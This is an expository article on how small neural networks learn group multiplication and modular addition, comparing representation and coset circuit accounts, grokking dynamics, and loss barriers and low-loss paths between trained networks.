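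Every representation of S5 can be built from seven basic ones, called irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every shuffle and is useless for the task. The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation has dimension 4 and rearranges lists of five numbers that add up to zero. Multiplying it by the sign gives the sign-standard representation, which also has dimension 4. The last three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

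### The representation circuit

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose group elements by multiplying representation matrices. The embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer computes their product ρ(ab), and the output weights give each candidate c the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

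The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so c = ab always has the highest score. If different elements have different matrices, no other answer ties with it. The clock circuit is a special case in which each frequency is a representation of modular addition by 2×2 rotation matrices.

The main network Chughtai and colleagues studied had 128 hidden ReLU neurons and trained on 40% of the pairs. The traces of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120 logits. Replacing the logits with these two components lowered the test loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign, and 2 never activated. After a change of coordinates, they could read the standard matrix ρ(ab) off the hidden layer with an error below 10⁻⁸. Removing that matrix raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the loss from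 random guessing, while removing the sign raised it only to 0.0009.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most relied on two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. The sign-standard representation and the two of dimension 5 appeared less often, and the one of dimension 6 never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to learn low-dimensional representations more often, but that doesn't explain why standard was much more common than sign-standard, which has the same dimension. They concluded that networks learn circuits from the same family, but which ones they learn is somewhat arbitrary.

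Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies two 4×4 matrices, which is the central step in their account.

### The coset circuit

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same architecture on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six cards. They noticed that a neuron's input from a took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In their worked example, the input from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on a's coset, and the input from b takes the same five values. The two inputs cancel exactly when ab moves the card in one particular place to another. A neuron that responds therefore rules out every answer that makes this move, and enough such neurons leave only ab.

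S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to test all of them against every neuron. More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of over a million. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks on S5 and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the remaining two.

Stander and colleagues rejected the representation circuit account because, apart from the sign representation, they found no representation matrices in the weights and no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies any. The account also does not predict that neurons are constant on cosets, whereas a function that is constant on cosets automatically involves only a few representations. The two accounts also classify circuits differently. The cosets of one ten-element subgroup appeared with one of the five-dimensional representations in some networks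 and with the other in the rest, although the neurons behaved the same way.

Their last argument came from interventions. For instance, when they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset circuit explains this, because it depends only on whether a neuron's input is zero, and a ReLU also turns the negative half of the non-zero inputs into zero.

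### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that a coset circuit could use. The results nevertheless went in the same direction:

| Intervention | S5: accuracy, loss | Addition mod 53: accuracy, loss |
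|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 0.000002 | 99.55%, 0.071 |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of the left embedding | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Flip the signs of both embeddings | 100%, 0.000002 | 99.69%, 0.066 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100%, 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |

So the interventions are compatible with the coset circuit but do not rule out other circuits. Wu and colleagues explain the last row by writing the ReLU of x as the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the useful signal.

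Their own account starts from a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange, which they call a ρ-set. The smallest one for the standard representation has five vectors, one for each place. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so 25 neurons here. Their general formula then becomes quite simple. The network assigns a number v₁ to v₅ to each of the five places, and the neuron for places i and j computes

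$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{a^{-1}(i)}-v_{b(j)}\big),$$

where b(j) is the place to which b moves the card in place j, and a⁻¹(i) is the place from which a moves a card to place i. If these are the same place, ab moves the card in place j to place i and the neuron is silent. Otherwise the two numbers differ, and if the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that makes this move. Adding up all 25 neurons gives the answer c the score

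$$-\tfrac12\sum_{m=1}^{5}\big|v_{g(m)}-v_m\big|,\qquad g=a^{-1}cb^{-1},$$

apart from a constant. For c = ab, g leaves every place alone and the score is 0. Every other answer has a negative score, provided that the five numbers are all different. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in Stander and colleagues' neuron, the closest wrong answers score −2.

This also shows how both teams could find evidence in the same layer. The 25 neurons test, for every i and j, whether ab moves the card in place j to place i. The results, arranged in a table of ones and zeros, form the permutation matrix of ab, which consists of the standard representation and the trivial one. The activations therefore contain this matrix up to a change of coordinates, as Chughtai and colleagues found. But the network computes it by comparing numbers, and Stander and colleagues were right that no step multiplies matrices.

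The size of the smallest ρ-set also explains most of the pattern across seeds. These are the sizes that follow from Wu and colleagues' lists, with the resulting neuron counts:

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 (by a shortcut) |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First of dimension 5 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
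| Second of dimension 5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension 6 | 6 | 20 | 400 |

A complete circuit for the standard representation needs a quarter as many neurons as one for sign-standard, which has the same dimension. A complete circuit for the representation of dimension 6 would need more than three times the 128 neurons available. For the second representation of dimension 5, Wu and colleagues report that the smallest set has 12 vectors, but one of the subgroups they list gives a set of ten, so a complete circuit fits into 128 neurons.

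To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy faster than running all 14,400 inputs. On 100 networks trained on S5, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them and often 0% for the others. The corresponding program for the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%, although they concede that its estimates may have been needlessly pessimistic. In 45 networks they could see a departure from their circuit, in which either the numbers v differed from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

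Later authors have not agreed on one description. McCracken and colleagues say the coset result refutes the claim that the representation circuit is universal, and conjecture that networks use approximate cosets on every group. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which also reports on networks trained on S5, mentions only the representation account in its review of earlier work.

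### How much ground truth is left

The two teams agreed on most of what they could measure in single neurons. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons restricted to one representation and nearly constant on cosets. The disagreement was about how the neurons work together. An experimenter therefore can't compare a "representation network" with a "coset network", because the labels describe the same networks. (Clock and pizza at least refer to networks with measurably different outputs.)

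Labels that don't depend on either explanation are safer, such as the representations a network uses, the ρ-sets and the numbers v. But even these labels fully account for only about half the networks. For the rest, an experimenter knows what each neuron responds to but not why the network as a whole gets the right answer, so they couldn't check a barrier between two such networks against a known algorithm.

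### Relabelling cannot change the representation

In modular addition, a suitable renaming of the numbers turns any frequency into any other. A renaming of S5 that preserves composition must have the form x → gxg⁻¹ for some fixed shuffle g, which amounts to renumbering the five places. (Mathematicians say that all automorphisms of S5 are inner.) The trace does not change under such a renaming, since

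$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(gxg^{-1})=\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(g)\rho(x)\rho(g)^{-1}\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(x).$$

Different irreducible representations have different traces, so no renaming can turn the standard representation into the sign-standard one, or one of the five-dimensional representations into the other. The task also allows separate renamings of its inputs and outputs. For example, replacing a with ah⁻¹ and b with hb leaves ab unchanged. Such renamings don't change the representation either, although the one in this example permutes the numbers v₁ to v₅.

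S6 is the only symmetric group on three or more cards whose elements can be renamed in ways that do not come from relabeling the cards. One of these renamings exchanges the standard representation with another 5-dimensional representation. If the starting weights and training pairs are random, training does not depend on the elements' names, so networks should learn these two representations equally often. The same argument predicts that networks are equally likely to learn every frequency in modular addition, but it does not predict the relative chances of different representations in S5.

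Two networks on S5 with different representations therefore differ in more than the representation's label. A standard circuit sorts the permutations into five cosets and needs 25 neurons, while the smaller of the five-dimensional circuits sorts them into six and needs 36. Both follow the same template, but there is a stronger case for calling them different mechanisms than there is for two clocks with different frequencies.

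### Two networks with the same representation

Two networks can also differ within one representation. In the representation account, a network can insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the two stored matrices without changing the product:

$$\big(\rho(a)Q\big)\big(Q^{-1}\rho(b)\big)=\rho(a)\rho(b).$$

In Wu and colleagues' circuit, a rotation Q turns the numbers v into Qv. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the standard representation, no wrong answer scores higher than the right one, whatever the five numbers are. The solutions therefore form a continuous family, much as phases do for modular addition.

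None of the three teams interpolated between two trained networks in their main experiments. In the closest comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced trained weights with the nearest exact circuit, which lowered the loss in every network that fitted their explanation. The barriers below are new calculations from their formula, not measurements.

If two networks have complete standard circuits, the neurons for the same i and j can be paired. Paired neurons have equal outgoing weights, and their incoming weights are proportional to the numbers v. Every network on the line between the two networks is therefore a circuit of the same kind, and its numbers v are a weighted average of theirs.

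If both networks rank the five places in the same order, all scores change linearly along the line between them. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss never rises above the interpolated loss of the endpoints, and the barrier is zero. But if each network's ranking is random, only one pair of networks in 120 has the same order.

With different orders, two of the averaged numbers must coincide somewhere on the line. Suppose the first network has the numbers 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20, and the second has the same numbers with the first two exchanged. The midpoint network has 15, 15, 0, −10 and −20, so it cannot distinguish the first two places. On every input the right answer ties with one wrong answer, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.0002 at the ends. Rescaling the logits cannot break a tie, so it does not remove this barrier, unlike the one between different frequencies.

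The sign representation does break the tie, because the two tied answers differ by a single swap, so one is even and the other is odd. If both networks also contain the same sign circuit, and it gives the right answer a lead of 10 over every answer of the wrong sign, the midpoint loss falls to about 0.00014. Stander and colleagues found sign neurons in every network they trained. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the correlations imply that the sign supplied about 40% of the average lead over answers one swap away. A well-chosen alignment should therefore leave little or no barrier in many cases for the most common combination, sign and standard. The exceptions are lines on which three or more numbers nearly coincide, or two separate pairs do so at the same point, because some of the tied answers then have the same sign.

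The extreme exception is a pair with opposite numbers, v and −v. Their scores are identical because the formula contains only absolute differences. Stander and colleagues in effect built such pairs when they flipped the signs of both embeddings, which left the accuracy at 100% and the loss at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Halfway between a network and its flipped copy, all embeddings are zero, so the hidden activations are also zero and the loss is at least 4.79. This barrier follows from the architecture and applies to trained networks.

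Reordering the neurons removes the barrier if every neuron has a partner with the opposite signs, but the minimal circuit with 25 neurons has no such partners. Averaging over all renamings of the inputs, as in the argument for different frequencies, gives a lower bound on the midpoint loss that holds for every neuron order. For the numbers 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20, without a sign circuit, the bound is about 0.73. The two networks have the same representation, cosets and outputs, but no reordering connects them linearly. An alignment method that could also flip all the signs of one network would remove the barrier completely.

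### Two networks with different representations

When two networks share no representation, weight matching gives every possible pairing of their neurons the same score, because the matrix entries of different irreducible representations are orthogonal. The same happens in modular addition when two networks use different frequencies.

The outcome at the midpoint depends on spare width. A complete standard circuit and a complete circuit for the first representation of dimension 5 need 61 neurons together, so both fit into a layer of 128. If the other neurons are silent, an experimenter can pair every active neuron with a silent one. The midpoint's logits are then exactly (f_A+f_B)/4, as in Ito and colleagues' rule for two-layer networks. If the right answer's logit leads by at least 10 in both networks, it leads by at least 5 at the midpoint, so the predictions remain correct. The loss is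 at most 0.59 there and at most 0.005 at the ends. So networks with different representations can be linearly connected after logit rescaling, even though no relabelling can turn one into the other.

Trained networks have far fewer spare neurons. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, only 2 of the 128 neurons were silent, although 27 would have been enough for its two circuits. Most active neurons would therefore be paired with an active neuron from the other representation, and the ReLU would act on their sum rather than on each separately. The rule would then no longer hold, and the barrier would have to be measured.

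## Memorising and generalising solutions within one training run

A single training run can produce both a network that has memorised its training pairs and one that has learned modular addition. These two differ more in mechanism than networks using the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. After about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), Nanda and colleagues' transformer had memorised its 3,830 training pairs but did badly on the other pairs. By epoch 14,000 it solved both sets. Neurons keep their positions during training, so an experimenter can interpolate between the checkpoints from these two epochs without aligning them first. Measuring the loss along that path tests the inference that networks with no barrier between them share a mechanism.

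### Restricted and excluded loss

To follow the two solutions separately, Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies of the finished network and split the logits of every earlier checkpoint into three parts:

$$f = f_0 + f_{\text{key}} + f_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here f₀ is a constant, f_key contains the waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five frequencies, and f_rest is everything else. They then defined two losses:

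$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(f_0+f_{\text{key}}),\qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(f_0+f_{\text{rest}}).$$

The restricted loss measures how well the clock circuit would do alone, and the excluded loss measures how well the network would do on the training pairs without that circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five that the clock circuit uses should badly damage the circuit but have little effect on memorisation.

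| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The excluded loss rises thousands of epochs before the test loss drops. During that time the network relies more and more on the clock circuit, even for pairs it has already memorised. The circuit doesn't yet improve the test loss because the remaining logits interfere with its answers on held-out pairs. The test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, after weight decay has removed most of the memorising weights.

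Both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so they can show this progress only after training. Other tasks may also lack such early progress. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted the measures to networks that decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. In four runs, the restricted loss stayed near chance for thousands of epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

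### Two circuits in competition

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found coexisting circuits in a task called sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few particular bits of a longer string add up to an odd number. Before grokking, a dense subnetwork that generalised poorly dominated the predictions. Then the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank, and the small group took over. (In modular addition the generalising circuit is sparse in its frequencies but not in its neurons, since most of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' main network belong to it.)

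Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one. They call a circuit efficient if it reaches a low loss with small weights. Larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss, but larger weights increase the weight decay penalty. Once both circuits exist, training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Memorisation comes first because it is faster to learn. But memorising each additional pair requires larger weights, while the generalising circuit handles all pairs with weights of the same size. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

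From this they predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and then found both. A network that generalises perfectly goes back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size. A network trained from scratch on a dataset of about the critical size can show a delayed rise in test accuracy that stops at a middling level.

Later work still describes a competition between memorising and generalising solutions but questions the role of weight decay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) reports that grokking sets in near the network size at which memorising and generalising take equal time, although the predicted size is systematically off. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) presents networks that grok modular addition without weight decay while their total weight grows, and offers them as counterexamples to the efficiency account. These networks show that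 grokking does not require the weights to shrink. However, efficiency compares two circuits at equal loss, so a network whose weights grow throughout training could still end with the more efficient circuit.

### Do basins correspond to algorithms?

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Nanda and colleagues' results to argue that during grokking the weights implement more and more of both the memorising and the generalising algorithm at the same time, while the loss mainly reflects the one that currently determines the output. A plot of the loss would therefore show a single wide basin. In the more common picture, which the post rejects, the network falls into a memorising basin, moves around on its floor, and eventually finds a way into a separate generalising basin. The post suggests instead imagining two basins added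 together, one for each algorithm, with gradient descent moving down both at once. Its author worries that an unwanted algorithm could build up in the same way inside a network that seems to behave well.

One commenter replied that all points in a basin must share the same algorithm, including its intermediate steps. By that definition, every mixture of memorisation and clock circuit is a separate algorithm, and the network passes through dozens of basins during training. Another participant objected that the plot of the excluded loss is evidence against this. The disagreement is largely about what "basin" means. The commenter's definition allows a network to move between basins without any rise in the training loss, so a basin is no longer a region surrounded by higher loss, and barriers can't be used to find its edges.

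*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the same commenter's expectation that training ends in the largest basin. On modular arithmetic, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss produced very flat networks that still only memorised, while networks trained with weight decay grokked. Flatness is only a rough proxy for basin size, so this evidence is indirect.

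Another commenter cited papers by Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues, reading them as showing that two networks lie in the same basin, after reordering, if and only if they generalise in similar ways. The answer was that both papers support this only for straight paths between networks. Lubana and colleagues also connected dissimilar networks by quadratic paths. Training rarely moves in a straight line, so the post and the two papers can all be right.

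Participants also discussed Lubana and colleagues' theoretical argument that low-loss paths exist between dissimilar networks. One participant first thought that the proof failed, then concluded that it holds if some layer has two hidden neurons per training example. For 3,830 training pairs that would be 7,660 neurons, fifteen times as many as Nanda and colleagues' transformer has, so the theorem doesn't cover that network.

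The post's claim that a network can contain both the memorising and generalising algorithms at once holds up well for modular addition and sparse parity. Its claim that the generalising algorithm grows almost from the start is too strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the network didn't use the key frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs, and Lin and Wang found hardly any early sign of the rule in their parity task. The post also doesn't show that straight-line barriers are uninformative about algorithms, because its evidence comes from a training path, which can bend.

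### Which data the loss is measured on

Held-out loss can change steeply along a path where training loss is flat. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a simple example, a linear model that learns to add three numbers. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 1, 1), but a plane of weights fits the training data. In four runs, training first reached this plane and then moved directly to its point of smallest norm, which is close to (1, 1, 1).

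Suppose the only training example is 1+1+1 = 3. The training loss is then zero at the weights (3, 0, 0), at (1, 1, 1), and everywhere on the line between them. On the held-out sum 2+4+6 = 12, the model outputs 6 at (3, 0, 0), 9 at the midpoint, and 12 at (1, 1, 1), so its squared error falls from 36 to 9 to 0 along the line.

Neither loss has a barrier under Entezari and colleagues' definition. Under the definition in *Git Re-Basin*, the held-out loss has a barrier of 18, entirely because the first model's held-out loss is high.

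The same holds for some models that grok with cross-entropy. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) found grokking in logistic regression, where they could strictly define memorising and generalising solutions. The cross-entropy of such a model is convex in its weights on any dataset, so a straight line between two solutions can't have a barrier in training or test loss. Like the linear models that Lubana and colleagues mention, logistic regression is therefore a counterexample to the claim that solutions with no barrier between them share a mechanism, although it has no hidden neurons that could form a circuit.

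Transformers show a similar contrast between the two losses. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted the losses of networks with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' against the size of their weights. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small weights and low for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, and low only in between. Memorising networks with large weights therefore share a flat stretch of training loss with generalising ones. (Each point on these curves is a separately optimised network, so they are not interpolations.)

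Held-out loss also depends on which pairs are held out. If 20+10 is in the training set, a network that ignores the order of its inputs can answer 10+20 from memory. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tested a split of addition mod 97 that keeps both orders of a pair on the same side of the split. None of the ten runs grokked, although the training set was as large as in the random split that normally produces grokking. Held-out loss on a random split therefore also reflects whether a network has learned that order doesn't matter. Lin and Wang avoid this in their modular-addition task by using only one order of each pair.

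### Interpolations that researchers have measured

The training run is a curved path from the memorising to the generalising network. In a run described in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000. The training loss then fell, with only short upward spikes, from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%.

There is much less evidence about the straight line. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, plotted losses along lines through the weights of two-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic. One line runs from the weights just after grokking in the direction of the starting weights. The training loss has two minima along this line, but the validation loss is low at only one. Because they rescaled the direction neuron by neuron, their lines may not pass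 through the checkpoint used to set the direction, so the plots don't give a loss barrier between two checkpoints.

Lin and Wang measured loss barriers, but between networks that had both generalised. They copied a network at many points on the plateau between memorisation and grokking, trained each copy with a slightly different weight decay for 500 epochs, and then returned to the original setting. Once a copy and the original had each reached 95% test accuracy, Lin and Wang computed the test loss at 51 points on the line between their weights. Copies made early in the plateau could end up separated from the original by a barrier, which shrank towards zero for copies made later.

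In addition mod 67, the barriers were low even for copies made fairly early, when the original network's accuracy on held-out pairs was still at chance. This suggests that training had largely determined which generalising solution a network would reach while it was still memorising. The frequencies may have been fixed by then, but Lin and Wang did not compare them.

They also repeated the experiment on addition mod 97 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of weight decay. The test-loss barrier was close to zero for most copies, while the training-loss barrier was substantial for early copies and disappeared only for late ones. So two networks that both generalise can have a substantial barrier in training loss but almost none in test loss. One possible reason is that averaging the networks cancels some of their separate errors on held-out pairs.

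As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss barrier on the straight line between a memorising checkpoint and a grokked one from the same modular-addition run.

### A calculation for the unmeasured pair

A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons keeps its memorising and its clock circuit in separate neurons. At the earlier checkpoint, the clock neurons already point in their final direction, but their incoming and outgoing weights have only a share s of their final size. At the later checkpoint, the memorising neurons have vanished. Scaling both sets of a neuron's weights by s scales its output by s². If the right answer leads by 10 on training pairs at both checkpoints, the clock circuit supplies 10s² of the earlier lead and memorisation the other 10(1−s²). At a share t of the way to the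 later checkpoint, the lead is

$$10(1-s^2)(1-t)^2+10\big(s+(1-s)t\big)^2=10\big(1-2(1-s)\,t(1-t)\big).$$

The logit margin on training examples is lowest at the midpoint, where it equals 5(1+s). For p = 113, the training loss there is 0.56 if the clock circuit has not begun to form (s = 0), 0.06 if its weights are at half size (s = 0.5), and 0.014 at s = 0.8. The barrier therefore shrinks as the circuit forms, even while test accuracy is still low.

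For held-out pairs, suppose that memorisation favours one wrong answer as strongly as it favours the right answer on training pairs. With s = ½, the line then looks like this:

| Share of the way to the grokked network | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 5.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The training loss has a barrier of 0.055 and the held-out loss has none. Training accuracy is 100% along the whole path, while held-out accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% about 27% of the way along it. In a real network the jump would be more gradual, because memorisation disturbs some pairs more than others.

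Nanda and colleagues' transformer could have a higher barrier. It multiplies more weight matrices in succession, which would shrink the logits further at the midpoint, and both circuits read from the same embedding, so they can interfere with each other. If its barrier were as low as this model's, training loss alone would show almost no barrier between a network that memorises and one that performs modular addition. Held-out loss at the two endpoints would distinguish them without any interpolation.

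## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained modular-addition networks

A curved path can go around a loss barrier. Researchers have found such paths between independently trained networks that add modulo 97, but this does not mean that the networks share an algorithm.

### Ten paths for addition mod 97

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes ten trials in which the experimenters trained two transformers from different random starting weights and then searched for a low-loss path between them. Each transformer had two blocks, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons per block. The transformers represented each symbol by a vector of 128 numbers and were trained with 10% dropout.

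Along all ten paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 input pairs, so no network on a path got more than 14 of them wrong. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.57.

The search held out none of the 9,409 pairs when it retrained the networks along the path. Since no pair can have a negative loss, the average loss over any half of the pairs is still at most 0.003, twice the average over all of them.

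The paper conjectures that all weights with a loss of at most 0.0015 form one connected region, and notes that the paths support this but don't prove it. The conjecture covers every low-loss network, but the ten trials tested only networks produced by training. The paper doesn't identify the circuits at the ends of the paths, so it is unknown whether the two networks in each pair shared any frequencies. It also doesn't report the loss along the straight line between them.

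### How the search works

The search method comes from Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*. It starts at network A and heads for network B, changing only selected layers at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Move the weights of the selected layers a short distance towards B's weights.
2. Rescale each of these layers so that its weights have the same variance as at the start.
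3. Train the network on the data until the loss falls below a threshold or a maximum number of training steps is reached.
4. Rescale the layers again, which gives the next point on the path.

The rescaling replaces every weight w in a layer by

$$\bar w+\sqrt{\frac{v}{\sigma^2}}\,(w-\bar w),$$

where w̄ is the layer's average weight, σ² its current variance and v the variance it should have. It is needed because averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller. If a layer has variance 1 in both networks and the two sets of weights are uncorrelated, their average has variance ½.

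For modular addition, the length of each move was 0.2% of the remaining distance plus 0.002, so a layer at a distance of 5 from its target would move by 0.012. The search moved the embedding first, then the first block, the second block and the output matrix. Within each block, it moved the query, key and value matrices of one attention head at a time, in that order, and then the hidden layer. If each of these parts has one phase, there are 28 phases. At 400 moves per phase, that makes 11,200 moves, each followed by up to 400 training steps.

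Tian and colleagues tested which steps of the method matter by leaving them out in experiments on an image classifier. When they moved all layers at once, the search hit the known loss barrier and eventually stalled. The loss rose above 4 without the training step and reached about 0.2 without the rescaling, compared with 0.04 for the full method. So the path depends on continual training and rescaling, and the networks along it are new solutions that training found near the route.

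A series of low-loss points gives a continuous low-loss path only if the loss also stays low between them. Tian and colleagues checked this for several image classifiers by measuring the loss on the straight segments between successive points, and it stayed low. The paper on modular addition does not mention this check.

The path also ends near B but does not reach it exactly. In the main experiments with image classifiers, the distance to the target fell below 0.1 in every layer. For modular addition, the paper plots the distance for each layer and describes it as decreasing gradually, but does not give the final distance. Because every point on the path has low loss, the nearly equal losses at the first and last points are not evidence that the path reached B. If the remaining distance is small, a short straight segment could probably connect the last point to B without raising the loss.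 Confirming this would require measuring the loss along the segment, since it is also an interpolation between two networks.

A path with low training loss can still pass through networks that generalise poorly. On the path between two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the test loss rose although the training loss stayed low. In modular addition, this could go unnoticed when no pairs are held out, because a network that had memorised all 9,409 answers would count as a valid point on the path.

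### A path between any two circuits

If two networks have enough spare neurons, we can write down a low-loss path between them without any search. Take two networks with one hidden layer of the same width, and suppose that each needs at most half of its neurons. The weights of the others are zero. Reorder B's neurons so that the ones it needs are in positions that A leaves empty. Three straight pieces then lead from A to B:

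1. Write B's incoming weights into A's empty neurons. Their outgoing weights are still zero, so the logits don't change.
2. Reduce the outgoing weights of A's neurons to zero while raising those of B's neurons to their full size.
3. Set the incoming weights of A's neurons to zero. Their outgoing weights are already zero, so the logits again stay the same.

Only the second piece changes the network's function. If t is the share of this piece already covered, the logits are a weighted average of the two networks' logits. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so

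$$L\big((1-t)f_A+t f_B\big)\;\le\;(1-t)\,L(f_A)+t\,L(f_B).$$

The loss therefore never rises above the interpolated loss of the endpoints. This holds for every set of inputs, including held-out pairs, and for any circuits the two networks contain. For example, one network can use the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm, or one can memorise and the other generalise.

The straight line between the same two networks can have a high barrier. The following comparison is for Gromov's network with squaring neurons, and assumes that every wrong answer trails the right one by 10 in both A and B (p = 113):

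| Point | A's neurons: incoming / outgoing weights | B's neurons: incoming / outgoing weights | Logits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | full / full | zero / zero | f_A | 0.005 |
| After piece 1 | full / full | full / zero | f_A | 0.005 |
| Middle of piece 2 | full / half | full / half | (f_A + f_B)/2 | 0.005 |
| After piece 2 | full / zero | full / full | f_B | 0.005 |
| End | zero / zero | full / full | f_B | 0.005 |
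| Midpoint of the straight line | half / half | half / half | (f_A + f_B)/8 | 2.32 |

The curved path avoids the barrier of 2.3 by changing the incoming and outgoing weights one after the other instead of both at once.

The construction works even if B's neurons must end up in their original order. A neuron can be moved by copying its incoming weights into an empty neuron, shifting its outgoing weights to the copy, and then clearing the old position. The two copies respond identically, so their joint output stays constant during the shift. With one empty neuron, a series of such moves can produce any order.

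Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that adding neurons can connect isolated zero-loss solutions. They assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has a unique solution except for the order of its neurons. If that network has three hidden neurons, the solution has 3! = 6 isolated copies, and adding a fourth neuron connects them all in a set made up of 60 flat pieces. In deeper networks, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough.

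The theorem is about copies of a single solution, so it doesn't cover two circuits with different frequencies. It also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

### Changing phases and frequencies along a path

Solutions to modular addition can differ by more than neuron order, because their phases can vary continuously. Varying the phases gives another kind of curved path, which needs no spare neurons. In the exact version of Gromov's solution with nine neurons per frequency, shifting every φ and every ψ by 40° gave a network with the same logits, but the straight line between the original and shifted networks had a loss barrier of about 0.12 under every neuron order.

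The logits are also the same at every angle in between, as long as the outgoing phases turn by twice as much. Turning the phases gradually from 0° to 40° in this way therefore keeps the loss constant. The loss rises along the straight line because the line cuts across the circle on which the phases lie, which makes the waves smaller.

Frequencies can't change gradually in this way, because they have to be whole numbers. But a network can exchange its frequencies one at a time, which takes far fewer spare neurons than replacing the whole circuit at once. Suppose A and B each use five frequencies, with none in common and nine neurons per frequency. Replacing all five at once takes 45 spare neurons, while replacing them one by one takes nine, because each exchange frees the neurons for the next. Between exchanges, the network is a clock with five frequencies, some from A and some from B. The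 loss on the path never exceeds the highest loss among these intermediate clocks and the two endpoints.

### When a path is guaranteed

Real networks rarely have neurons whose weights are exactly zero. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues gave a more realistic condition in 2019. As Şimşek and colleagues summarise the result, dropout-stable ReLU networks, which can lose half of their neurons without a significant increase in loss, are connected by low-loss paths made of straight segments.

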